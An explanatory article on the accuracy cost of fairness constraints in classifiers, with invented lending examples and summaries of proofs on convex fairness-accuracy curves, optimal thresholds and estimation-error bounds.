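# Why fairness-constrained classifiers lose accuracy faster as the fairness tolerance tightens

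## Scores, fairness tolerance and the two parts of an accuracy loss

A classifier is a rule that uses information about people to sort them into classes, such as applicants to approve and applicants to refuse. Banks screen loan applications with classifiers, which are also used in hiring, university admissions and criminal justice. Because classifiers can favour one sex or race over another, researchers have developed ways to keep the difference between groups below a chosen limit. This limit usually reduces accuracy. Xian and Zhao (2024) report in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that, in experiments, accuracy also "tends to drop more rapidly in the high fairness regime", where the limit is close to zero. They give two possible reasons: the trade-off between fairness and accuracy may itself get steeper, and errors in a model's estimates may do more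 damage when the limit is tight.

### The label score and the 1/2 cut-off

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. (All the lending figures in this section are invented.) In group A, 600 applicants would repay and 400 would default. In group B, 400 would repay and 600 would default. The lender cannot observe in advance who would repay, and has only features such as income and education. It uses these to compute a label score η, the probability that an applicant's true label is positive. Here, a positive label means that the applicant would repay.

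| Group | Label score η | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| A | 0.75 | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| A | 0.27 | 440 | 120 | 320 |
| B | 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| B | 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| B | 0.16 | 500 | 80 | 420 |

Approving an applicant with score η is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing one is a mistake with probability η. Among rules based on the same information, the lender therefore makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone whose score is above 1/2. Under this rule, the lender approves 560 people in group A and 300 in group B. It lends to 140 people who default and refuses 280 who would have repaid, which makes 420 errors in 2,000 decisions, or 21%.

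The cut-off of 1/2 applies only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) show in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that the same reasoning works with unequal costs. If a default hurts the lender four times as much as a missed good loan, the cut-off rises to 0.8. A more serious complication is that the table lists true probabilities, while a real lender has only estimates learned from past loans.

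### Three fairness criteria

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, asks for equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The 1/2 cut-off approves 56% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 0.26. These decisions would close it:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate | Approved who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 435 |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 320 |

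Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. A lender with perfect predictions would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and would have to make 200 deliberate mistakes to equalise the rates. They add that demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

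Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people whose true label is positive. Among applicants who would repay, the 1/2 cut-off approves 80% in group A and 60% in group B. If the lender also approves group B's 200 applicants with a score of 0.40, the rates agree:

| Group | Would repay | Of these, approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| B | 400 | 320 | 80% |

Those decisions still treat future defaulters differently, since they give loans to 20% of them in group A and 30% in group B. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in the same paper, forbids that too. It demands equal opportunity plus equal rates of positive decisions among people whose true label is negative. One way to meet it is to approve only the top batch in each group:

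| Group | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default |
|---|---|---|
| A | 360 of 600 (60%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The lender now turns away the 160 applicants in group A with a score of 0.75, three quarters of whom would have repaid. Its error rate is 25%, compared with 23% under equal opportunity and 24.5% under demographic parity. These are the lowest error rates at which this lender can meet each criterion exactly, given the true scores.

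All three criteria depend only on four counts for each group: how many applicants who would repay are approved and how many are refused, and the same two counts for applicants who would default. An auditor with those counts can check any of the criteria without knowing how the classifier works.

### The tolerance

Few applications require exact equality between groups. The fairness tolerance, α, is the largest difference between groups that the classifier is allowed. Under demographic parity, α = 0.10 lets approval rates differ by up to ten percentage points, and α = 0 requires them to be equal. Under equalized odds, the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate must both stay within α. The term "high-fairness regime" means small values of α, with no agreed numerical boundary.

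The tolerance a lender sets, called the nominal disparity, is also different from the gap it gets on new data, called the achieved disparity. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) reports both for its method on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The achieved disparity averaged 0.096 at a tolerance of 0.10 and 0.008 at a tolerance of zero, slightly above the limit in the second case.

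### Classifiers that do not receive the group

An attribute-aware classifier takes the person's group as an input, while an attribute-blind classifier does not, although its developers usually had group records to train with. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) cites the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions as a legal reason to leave the group out, and *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) gives privacy as another reason.

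Leaving the group out does not make the decisions equal, because other features, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings, can reveal it. Leaving it out also makes the inequality harder to correct. In the example, an aware lender can reach demographic parity with a cut-off of 0.75 for group A and 0.25 for group B, plus a lottery that gives loans to 100 of the 160 applicants at exactly 0.75. Exact equality often requires some randomness of this kind. A blind lender does not know which cut-off to apply to an applicant, because it does not see the applicant's group.

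A blind rule can use a group predictor, g, which is the probability that a person belongs to group A given what is known about them. Approving an applicant from group A widens the approval gap and approving one from group B narrows it, so the expected effect of approving an applicant of unknown group depends on g. With two groups of equal size, the effect is proportional to g/0.5 − (1 − g)/0.5, which is 1.2 for g = 0.8 and zero for g = 0.5. Xian and Zhao show that the best blind rule under demographic parity sets each person's cut-off to the average of the group cut-offs, weighted by g. If the group cut-offs were 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, an applicant with g = 0.8 would face a cut-off of 0.65.

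Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require probabilities that involve the unseen label, such as the probability that someone is in group A and would repay. An aware classifier can compute these from η alone, but a blind one has to estimate group and label together, which leaves more room for error.

### Ways to impose the constraint

Developers can intervene at three stages. Before training, they can reweight or resample the data, which requires no change to the training software but does not guarantee a fair model. During training, they can build the fairness constraint into the objective, but this makes the optimisation harder and sometimes unstable. After training, they can adjust the model's outputs so that its decisions meet the constraint. This is called post-processing, and it takes much less computation than retraining when the model is large.

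Most of the theory concerns post-processing, mainly because its errors are easier to analyze mathematically. Hou and Zhang prove, for two groups and most of the common criteria, that the most accurate classifier within a tolerance is the ordinary 1/2 rule with a shift. The size of the shift is the fairness multiplier, λ, which is also the rate at which the lowest attainable error rises as the tolerance tightens. A post-processing method can therefore estimate η, g and λ and put them into the formula, so errors can enter in only a few places. Post-processing is not always the best choice in practice. Xian and Zhao cite constructed problems in which training with the constraint does better, and an empirical study in which post-processing does better.

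### The fair optimum and excess risk

The fair optimum is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach within the tolerance, given perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Under demographic parity with α = 0.10, the lender has to shrink the gap from 0.26 to 0.10. The way to do this with the fewest added errors is to approve 160 of group B's applicants with a score of 0.40. Refusing such an applicant is a mistake 40% of the time and approving one is a mistake 60% of the time, so each change adds 0.2 expected errors. The 160 changes add 32 expected errors, raising the total from 420 to 452. The fair optimum is therefore 22.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points above the unconstrained minimum of 21%, and this difference is the accuracy loss due to the constraint.

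An actual lender, working from estimates, will usually do worse. Say its classifier keeps to the tolerance and gets 23.8% of decisions wrong. Its excess risk, the error of the classifier actually built minus that of the fair optimum at the same tolerance, is 1.2 points. The two quantities add up by definition:

**total accuracy loss = cost of the constraint + excess risk**

which here is 2.8 = 1.6 + 1.2. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, draw nearly the same line. They use "aleatoric" for the limit that the data distribution imposes on any classifier, and "epistemic" for the gap between a particular model and that limit.

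Excess risk can mislead when a classifier exceeds its fairness tolerance. Suppose the lender sets α = 0, but its approval rates differ by 0.06 and its error rate is 23.2%. The fair optimum at exact equality has an error rate of 24.5%, so the excess risk is −1.3 points. The lender's classifier appears to beat the optimum only because it violates the tolerance. The minimax paper by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban corrects for this by adding a penalty of λ times the amount by which the disparity exceeds the tolerance. In the example, λ is 0.25 at exact equality, so the penalty is 0.25 × 0.06 = 1.5 points and the corrected excess risk is 0.2 points. Without such a correction, comparisons at small tolerances need to include the achieved disparity alongside accuracy.

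### What a measured curve leaves open

A researcher with a test set can plot a classifier's error rate at each tolerance. The fair optimum does not appear on that plot, because finding it would take the true probabilities. Neither does the unconstrained minimum, so studies usually measure losses from the error of an ordinary trained model. That choice moves the whole curve up or down and does not affect its shape. The split between the two parts is the real gap in the evidence. Consider a city lender and a rural lender with identical curves (in percentage points):

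| Tolerance α | Total loss, both lenders | City: cost of constraint | City: excess risk | Rural: cost of constraint | Rural: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.00 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Both lenders lose one point of accuracy when the tolerance goes from 0.20 to 0.10, and three more when it goes from 0.10 to zero. Accuracy falls "faster" in the sense that each equal step of tightening reduces it by more than the last. For the city lender, the loss from the constraint itself accounts for all of the acceleration. For the rural lender, that loss rises by the same half point at each step, so the acceleration comes entirely from excess risk.

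Both patterns are possible in theory because the fair optimum's error can rise at an increasing rate and a small tolerance can magnify errors in the group predictor. At exact equality, better estimates from the same features could recover up to 3.5 points for the rural lender but at most half a point for the city lender. To recover more, the city lender would have to find more informative features, loosen the tolerance or choose another criterion.

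## Proofs under perfect knowledge: the best achievable accuracy already falls faster

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true label score η and, if it cannot see groups, the true group predictor g. It can then build the best fair classifier exactly, so its excess risk is zero. Even for this lender, each equal step towards exact equality lowers accuracy by at least as much as the step before it.

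### Why the curve is convex

Tightening the tolerance cannot reduce the fair optimum's error, because every classifier that satisfies α = 0.05 also satisfies α = 0.10. To show that the error also never rises more slowly as the tolerance tightens, the proof uses randomised classifiers, which can approve an applicant with a probability between zero and one.

Under demographic parity, the best classifier for the lender in the previous section has an error rate of 21% with an approval gap of 0.26, and 24.5% with no gap. For each application, the lender could toss a fair coin to choose between these two classifiers. Each group's approval rate would then be the average of its rates under the two classifiers, so the gap would be 0.13. The error rate would also be the average, 22.75%. The fair optimum at α = 0.13 must be at least as good as this mixture, and its error rate is 22.3%. The same reasoning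 works for any two tolerances and any weighting of the coin, so the curve never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

The lender's full curve has two straight pieces. As the gap narrows from 0.26 to 0.06, the lender approves group B's 200 applicants with a score of 0.40, and each hundredth cut from the gap lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Once they are all approved, the change that loses the least accuracy is to refuse group A applicants with a score of 0.75, which lowers accuracy by 0.25 points per hundredth. Under equal opportunity, the same lender's curve is a single straight line, because approving the 200 applicants closes the whole gap. Convexity therefore means that the rate of accuracy loss can't fall as the tolerance tightens, but it can stay constant.

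The coin argument works because error rates and approval gaps are both averages over people. It also covers equalized odds, which limits the larger of two gaps, because a mixture's larger gap is at most the average of the two classifiers' larger gaps. The argument fails for the ratio of approval rates, the measure behind the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Menon and Williamson (2017) caution in *The cost of fairness in classification* that their convexity proof does not cover this ratio. If one classifier approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and another approves 10% of both, the ratios are 0.5 and 1. An even mixture approves 45% and 25%, a ratio of 0.56, which is below the two classifiers' average of 0.75.

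### The optimal rule and its price

Approving an applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of errors by (1 − η) − η, or 1 − 2η. It also changes the gap between groups by φ, which is positive when the approval widens the lead of the favoured group, A. For an aware lender under demographic parity, φ is 1/p for an applicant from A and −1/p for one from B, where p is the share of the population in the applicant's group.

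The lender wants as few errors as possible with a gap of at most α. The usual method for such problems is to put a price λ on the gap and minimise the error rate plus λ times the gap. An approval then adds 1 − 2η + λφ, so the lender should approve whenever that sum is negative:

**approve if 2η − 1 > λφ**

The left side is the accuracy gained by approving, and the right side is the approval's effect on the gap, weighted by λ. If the 1/2 cut-off already satisfies the tolerance, λ is zero. Otherwise the lender raises λ until the gap shrinks to α, deciding at random for applicants exactly on the boundary if necessary.

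For an aware lender, φ is the same for everyone in a group, so the rule becomes a cut-off of 1/2 + λ/(2p) for group A and 1/2 − λ/(2p) for group B, where p is each group's share of the population. If the groups are the same size, the cut-offs are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ. Otherwise, the smaller group's cut-off moves further, because each decision changes that group's approval rate by more. For example, if group B is a tenth of the population and λ is 0.05, the cut-offs are about 0.53 for A and 0.25 for B.

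Equal opportunity also gives one cut-off per group, but φ is now proportional to η. This is because approving someone who is unlikely to repay hardly affects the approval rate among those who would repay. The cut-offs are 1/(2 − λ/q) for A and 1/(2 + λ/q) for B, where q is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and would repay. Equalized odds needs two Lagrange multipliers, one for each of its gaps.

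The fairness multiplier λ equals the slope of the curve because the last applicants whose decisions the lender changes lie on the boundary, where |2η − 1| equals |λφ|. Changing one more decision there adds |2η − 1| expected errors and moves the gap by |φ|, so the error added per unit of gap is |λ|. For an aware lender under demographic parity, this slope cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the population. If λ went higher, the lender would have to approve everyone in B or refuse everyone in A, and A would no longer be ahead. The true curve can therefore be steep near zero, but its slope there is bounded.

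Chen and colleagues describe the same rule as a ranking of decisions to reverse. Their "bias score" divides a decision's effect on the gap by the lender's confidence in that decision, and the lender reverses the decisions with the highest scores first. They compare this with university admissions, where narrowing a gender gap typically disadvantages applicants with borderline academic ability. Once the lender has reversed the borderline decisions, it can narrow the gap further only by reversing decisions it was more confident in.

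### An example with uniform scores

The lender's curve has corners because the table has only six distinct scores. Suppose instead that two groups of equal size have scores spread evenly, from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The lender sees each applicant's group and must satisfy demographic parity.

With a cut-off of 1/2, the classifier approves 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of group A and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group B, a gap of 0.25. Its error rate is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is 0.2875 in each group.

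To narrow the gap, the lender moves the cut-offs to 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t. Each approval rate changes by t/0.8 = 1.25t, so the gap becomes 0.25 − 2.5t. A tolerance of α therefore requires t = 0.4(0.25 − α). A reversed decision at distance u from 1/2 adds 2u expected errors, and adding these up from u = 0 to u = t gives t²/0.8 = 1.25t² in each group. Substituting for t gives

**added error = 0.2(0.25 − α)²**

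and the slope is λ = t = 0.4(0.25 − α).

| Tolerance α | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Error rate | Cost of this step (points) | Slope λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 28.75% | – | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 28.80% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 28.95% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 29.20% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 29.55% | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 30.00% | 0.45 | 0.10 |

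The last step reduces accuracy nine times as much as the first. Removing the first half of the disparity causes a quarter of the total loss, and removing the second half causes the rest. Every step changes the same number of decisions, but each changed decision reduces accuracy more than the one before it, because its underlying probability is further from 1/2.

These accuracy losses are small, though. Exact equality lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points in total, and even where accuracy falls fastest, closing the gap by one more point lowers it by only a tenth of a point. If a real classifier in this population lost five points of accuracy between α = 0.05 and zero, nearly all of that loss would be excess risk.

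### Flat, straight and steep curves

The curve is flat wherever the tolerance does not bind. In the uniform example, any α above 0.25 leaves accuracy unchanged. Menon and Williamson use the alignment between the label score and the group predictor to derive the tolerance at which accuracy begins to fall. If people who are likely to repay are no more likely to belong to one group than the other, the 1/2 cut-off produces little disparity and most tolerances do not reduce accuracy. The constraint also has less effect when the features contain little information about group membership.

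Once the tolerance binds, the added error is the average of |2η − 1| over the whole population, with a value of zero for anyone whose decision the constraint doesn't change. It is large when many decisions have to change and the lender is confident about them. A lender with perfect predictions is the extreme case, because it is certain about every decision. It would have to make 200 deliberate mistakes to reach demographic parity, which would raise its error rate by ten points, compared with 3.5 points for the lender with imperfect scores. Its total error rate would still be lower, at 10% compared with 24.5%.

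The perfect lender's curve is also straight, with a slope of 0.5, because this lender has no borderline applicants and every reversed decision adds one full error. Menon and Williamson show the same contrast with a single feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. When the label is positive exactly above zero and the group changes at some other point, accuracy falls in a straight line once it starts to fall. When the probability of a positive label instead rises smoothly with the feature, the line becomes a curve. The loss accelerates when decisions vary in confidence, because the lender can first reverse those that add the least expected error.

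The curve can be much steeper when the classifier cannot use group membership. Suppose people live in two equally large neighbourhoods, and 80% of residents in the first and 20% in the second belong to group A, with the rest in group B. Scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in the first neighbourhood and from 0 to 0.8 in the second, and both groups have the same score distribution within each neighbourhood. The 1/2 cut-off approves 57.5% of A and 42.5% of B, a gap of 0.15.

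An aware lender can close this gap with cut-offs of 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B, which lowers accuracy by 0.45 points. A blind lender can only set cut-offs by neighbourhood. To equalise the groups, it has to equalise the neighbourhoods, with cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.40, which lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. The slope at exact equality is 0.17 for the blind lender and 0.06 for the aware lender. Each decision the blind lender reverses has a smaller effect on the gap (|φ| is 1.2 instead of 2) because some of the people affected belong to the other group. Hou and Zhang make the same point about equal opportunity, where |φ| is small for people whose group is hard to predict from their features.

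If the neighbourhoods were 55% and 45% group A, the initial gap would be 0.025. Exact equality would still require equal approval rates in the two neighbourhoods and lower accuracy by 1.25 points, so the whole loss would occur as the gap shrank from 0.025 to zero. The slope at zero would be 1.0, twice the maximum for an aware lender with equal groups. Accuracy can thus drop sharply near exact equality even when the lender knows every probability exactly.

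An aware lender can always ignore group membership, so at any given tolerance its most accurate fair classifier is at least as accurate as a blind lender's.

### From two groups to many

Early results on optimal fair classifiers, including those of Hardt and colleagues, dealt with exact equality, which is a single point on the curve of accuracy against fairness tolerance. Menon and Williamson knew of no earlier derivation for approximate fairness. They treated the fairness constraint as a second classification problem, in which a fair classifier должен predict group membership badly. This gave them the optimal rule for demographic parity and equal opportunity, whether or not the classifier can use group membership as an input. The published version, *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018), presents the work as finding the best accuracy "for a given level of fairness".

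Menon and Williamson left λ as a number to tune. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues related it directly to the tolerance α using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the statistical test that detects the most true effects for a fixed rate of false alarms. Finding the most accurate fair classifier is a similar problem, with accuracy in place of detections and disparity in place of false alarms. The right λ is the one closest to zero that brings the disparity within α. Zeng and colleagues also proved convexity for every disparity measure that is linear in the classifier's decisions, and concluded that "the marginal cost of fairness increases" as the allowed disparity shrinks. Strictly, the marginal cost does not decrease, since some of the curves above are straight.

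*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026; first posted in 2025) extends the rule to several sensitive attributes at once, treating every combination of attributes, such as race and sex, as a separate group. Each group has its own multiplier, and the correction to a person's cut-off is a weighted sum of the probabilities that they belong to each combination of group and label. In this paper, the tolerance α limits each group's distance from the population average, so two groups can differ from each other by up to 2α. The paper also gives the optimal rule for ratio measures and for accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups.

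*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows more than two decisions, such as approve, refuse and refer to a loan officer. Its blind rule adjusts the probability of each class with one multiplier per constraint and picks the class with the highest result. The errors and disparities are still averages over people, so the coin argument still applies. The paper also covers populations with discrete scores, which many earlier proofs exclude. For these populations, the optimal rule may have to choose at random between tied classes.

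Because the curve is convex, a researcher can trace it by varying λ over a range and finding the best rule at each value, without solving a new constrained problem for every tolerance. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) takes this approach.

### Accuracy and fairness as complements

Elzayn and Goldin (2026) argue in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness and accuracy are better seen as complements, although these proofs may suggest that the two always conflict. The paper studies scores instead of decisions and assumes that the scores are calibrated over the whole population, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label.

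Such a score can be unfair in two ways. It has a calibration gap if people with the same score repay at different rates depending on their group. It has a balance gap if people with the same true label receive different average scores depending on their group. Elzayn and Goldin prove that

**weighted calibration gaps + weighted balance gaps = mean squared error × difference in group share**

where the last term is group A's share of the people with positive labels minus its share of those with negative labels. The weights are larger where there are more people and the groups overlap more.

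The lender from the previous section illustrates the identity. Its scores have a mean squared error of 0.158, and group A makes up 60% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default, so the right-hand side is 0.158 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.032. The scores are accurate within each group, so the calibration gaps are zero and the balance gaps must account for the full 0.032. Among applicants who would repay, the average score is 0.74 in group A and 0.59 in group B. Among those who would default, the averages are 0.38 and 0.27. Each difference has a weight of 0.12, and the weighted sum is 0.032.

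A more accurate score therefore has less total unfairness of these two kinds. An intervention that leaves the squared error unchanged can only reduce one kind by increasing the other, and one that raises the error increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin saw this pattern on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. When they penalised the balance gap among people with positive labels, that gap shrank, but calibration within groups got worse and total unfairness rose.

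This is consistent with the convex curve because the two results cover different notions of fairness. The identity concerns calibration and balance, and has no term for demographic parity. A perfect predictor has zero squared error, and so no unfairness in calibration or balance, but enforcing demographic parity still lowers its accuracy whenever the groups' true repayment rates differ by more than the tolerance.

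Equal opportunity and equalized odds are closer to balance, and the objection applies more strongly to them. A perfect predictor satisfies both without losing accuracy, so enough additional information would eventually remove the trade-off. But the convexity result applies to a fixed set of features, and better features would give a different curve. A lender with fixed features can reach equal opportunity only by approving or refusing some people against its best guess, and the accuracy it loses per unit of tightening cannot fall as the tolerance tightens.

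The identity is also a weaker guarantee of fairness than it may seem, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the total. A score could favour group A among people who repay and group B among people who default, and still have a total near zero.

### Who bears the loss

A fair classifier can close a gap between two groups' rates by raising the lower rate, lowering the higher one, or lowering both. "Leveling down" means reaching equality by making one or both groups worse off. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) analyses when the optimal fair classifier levels down, for two groups under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates. The disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate on the chosen criterion before the constraint is applied.

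For aware classifiers, tightening the tolerance never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate and never raises the advantaged group's. In the uniform example, exact equality raises group B's approval rate from 37.5% to 50% and lowers A's from 62.5% to 50%.

The share of approved applicants who repay rises from 75% to 80% in group A, where the lender approves fewer people, and falls from 65% to 60% in group B, where it approves more. Yang and colleagues prove that this share can never fall in group A or rise in group B. The error rate rises by 1.25 points in both groups, but the errors have different consequences. In group A, the lender refuses more people who would have repaid. In group B, it lends to more people who default, and Yang and colleagues note that a default can damage the borrower's credit score and make the whole group look riskier.

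Blind classifiers don't guarantee this, because they raise the cut-off for anyone whose features are typical of the advantaged group. Members of the disadvantaged group with those features, whom the paper calls "masked" candidates, lose approvals too.

Suppose again that two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people are 80% and 20% group A. In the first, 600 people have a score of 0.6 and 400 have a score of 0.1. In the second, 300 have a score of 0.9 and 700 have a score of 0.1. With the 1/2 cut-off, the blind lender approves 54% of group A and 36% of group B. The lender could close the gap by approving 300 people with a score of 0.1 in the second neighbourhood, which would add 240 expected errors. Refusing 300 people with a score of 0.6 in the first would add only 60. The fair optimum is therefore to refuse them, which lowers the approval rate to 30% for both groups, including group B, which the constraint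 was meant to help.

Both groups' rates can also rise, if the changes that lose the least accuracy are approvals of people who look disadvantaged. The paper gives conditions that guarantee each outcome, but they are strict. The condition for falling rates implies that the unconstrained rule approved nobody who looked disadvantaged. The example above levels down without meeting this condition, so levelling down is not limited to the cases the theorem covers.

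Outside those conditions, a group's approval rate can fall below its starting point at a moderate tolerance and rise above it at a smaller one. A blind lender that tries out one tolerance therefore cannot assume that a tighter one will move each group's approval rate in the same direction as the first did.

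## Proofs under imperfect predictors: which errors a small tolerance magnifies

A real lender has only estimates of the label score η and the group predictor g. If it treats them as exact in the formula for the optimal rule, its classifier may be less accurate than the fair optimum, less fair than the tolerance requires, or both. Xian and Zhao prove a separate limit on the damage from errors in each estimate. A small tolerance can magnify the effect of errors in the group predictor, but it does not raise the limit for errors in the label score. Their proof leaves out sampling error because it assumes that the lender knows how features are distributed in the population. Zhang and colleagues similarly divide the loss for problems with more than two possible decisions into parts due to errors in the predictors, errors in the estimated group statistics, and the limited sample.

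### Errors in the label score

Suppose that the group predictor is exact and the lender's scores, η̂, are not. At any tolerance, the excess risk is at most

**the average of 2|η̂ − η|**

over the population. The 2 is there because each error counts once for each possible decision. A score that is 0.02 too high makes approval look 0.02 safer than it is and refusal look 0.02 riskier. If the scores are off by two percentage points on average, the lender's error rate is at most four points above the fair optimum's, whether α is 0.20 or zero.

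The proof compares the fair optimum with the classifier that the lender builds from η̂. Whether a classifier stays within the tolerance depends on g and not on η, so both classifiers satisfy the same constraint. The lender could therefore have chosen the fair optimum, but chose its own classifier because that one's accuracy, as estimated from η̂, was at least as high. The lender's classifier can be less accurate than the fair optimum only if η̂ is wrong about applicants whom the two classifiers treat differently. For each of these applicants, the error in η̂ shifts the estimated difference in accuracy between approving and refusing by 2|η̂ − η|. Averaging this over everyone gives the bound, whatever the size of α.

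The actual loss is often far smaller than the bound. In the uniform example from the previous section, an aware lender faces scores from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. If the lender overestimates every score in group A by 0.02, the bound is 2 points. When the tolerance is too loose to matter, the lender approves people in A down to a true score of 0.48, which adds 0.025 points to its error rate. At exact equality, its cut-offs in true scores are 0.59 in A and 0.39 in B instead of 0.60 and 0.40, which adds 0.0125 points. The tight tolerance halves the excess risk in this case because the constraint fixes the distance between the two cut-offs, so the wrong scores can only shift both by the same amount.

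### Errors in the group predictor

Now suppose the scores are exact but the group predictor, ĝ, is wrong. g divided by the group's share of the population measures how over-represented the group is among people with given features. If half of the population belongs to group A and g is 0.8, the ratio is 1.6. Xian and Zhao define ε as the average absolute error in this ratio, for whichever group has the larger average. With two groups of equal size, ε = 0.05 means the group predictor is off by 0.025 on average.

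They prove that the classifier's true gap is at most α + ε and that its excess risk is at most

**2‖r‖ × min(1 − α, ε/(α + ε))**

where ‖r‖ is the largest expected error from any single decision, which cannot exceed 1.

The proof first shows that a classifier's gap computed with ĝ differs from its true gap by at most ε. The errors in the ratio average out to zero, so at most half of the total error can push a group's computed approval rate in the same direction. Each group's rate is therefore off by at most ε/2, and the errors for two groups add up to at most ε. The lender's classifier has a computed gap of at most α, so its true gap is at most α + ε.

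The same fact causes the loss of accuracy. The fair optimum has a true gap of at most α, but its computed gap may be as large as α + ε, in which case the lender wrongly rules it out as unfair. To bound this loss, Xian and Zhao alter the fair optimum until it passes. For a randomly chosen fraction β of applications, the altered classifier ignores the applicant's features and always gives the same answer, such as a refusal. A constant answer treats both groups alike whatever the group predictor, so the computed gap shrinks to at most (1 − β)(α + ε), which equals α when β = ε/(α + ε). The lender's classifier is the most accurate one that passes, so it is at least as accurate as the altered one. The altered classifier departs from the fair optimum for at most a fraction β of decisions, and Xian and Zhao allow an added error of up to 2‖r‖ for each. The alternative limit on β, 1 − α, applies because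 no gap can exceed 1.

A small α matters because shrinking a gap by a fixed amount takes a larger proportional change when the gap is small. With ε at 0.05, the mixture has to replace a fifth of the decisions to reduce a computed gap from 0.25 to 0.20, but five sixths of them to reduce it from 0.06 to 0.01.

The factor of 2‖r‖ is very cautious. A sharper bound, which Xian and Zhao do not state, follows from the same proof if the mixture uses the best constant classifier. This classifier approves everyone if most people would repay and refuses everyone otherwise. The mixture's error rate is then a weighted average of the fair optimum's and the constant's, with weights 1 − β and β, so

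**excess risk ≤ ε/(α + ε) × (error of the best constant − error of the fair optimum)**

The difference in brackets is the fair optimum's advantage over ignoring the features altogether. A faulty group predictor can destroy at most a share ε/(α + ε) of that advantage. For ε = 0.05, the shares are:

| Tolerance α | Largest share of the advantage lost |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
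| 0.01 | 83% |
| 0.00 | 100% |

At exact equality, even a tiny error in the group predictor means the classifier is guaranteed only to be no worse than a constant one. The fair optimum's advantage over the best constant classifier also shrinks as the tolerance tightens, because the fair optimum's error rises. With two possible decisions, the best constant classifier is wrong at most half the time, so the sharper bound never exceeds 50 percentage points. The original bound can reach 200 points, which is too large to limit an error rate that cannot exceed 100%.

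### When a wrong label score is also a wrong group predictor

In Xian and Zhao's theorem, the factor of 1/α applies to errors in the group predictor, and the bound for the label score does not contain α. Their discussion of the experiments also attributes the factor to the group predictor. The theorem should take precedence over the introduction to the December 2024 version, where they write that excess risk is more sensitive to errors in the estimated risk, which comes from the label score, when α is small.

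The two accounts overlap under equal opportunity and equalized odds, which compare groups defined partly by the true label. There, an aware lender computes its group predictor from η, so an error in η makes the group predictor wrong too, and a small tolerance can magnify that error. Under demographic parity, an aware lender's ε is zero, so there is no such error to magnify, although a limited sample is a separate source of error.

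Even under equal opportunity, some errors in the label score leave the computed gap unchanged. Because ε concerns the ratio of each estimate to its average, multiplying all of a group's scores by the same number has no effect. Suppose that past loan officers recorded half of group B's good borrowers as defaulters. A model trained on their records would halve every score in B, from 0.80, 0.40 and 0.16 to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.08. Consider a rule that approves the 300 applicants with the highest score in group B:

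| Approval rate in group B | True scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who would repay | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Among those who would default | 60 of 600 (10%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) |

The lender would compute the first rate correctly and more than double the second, which matters for equalized odds but not for equal opportunity.

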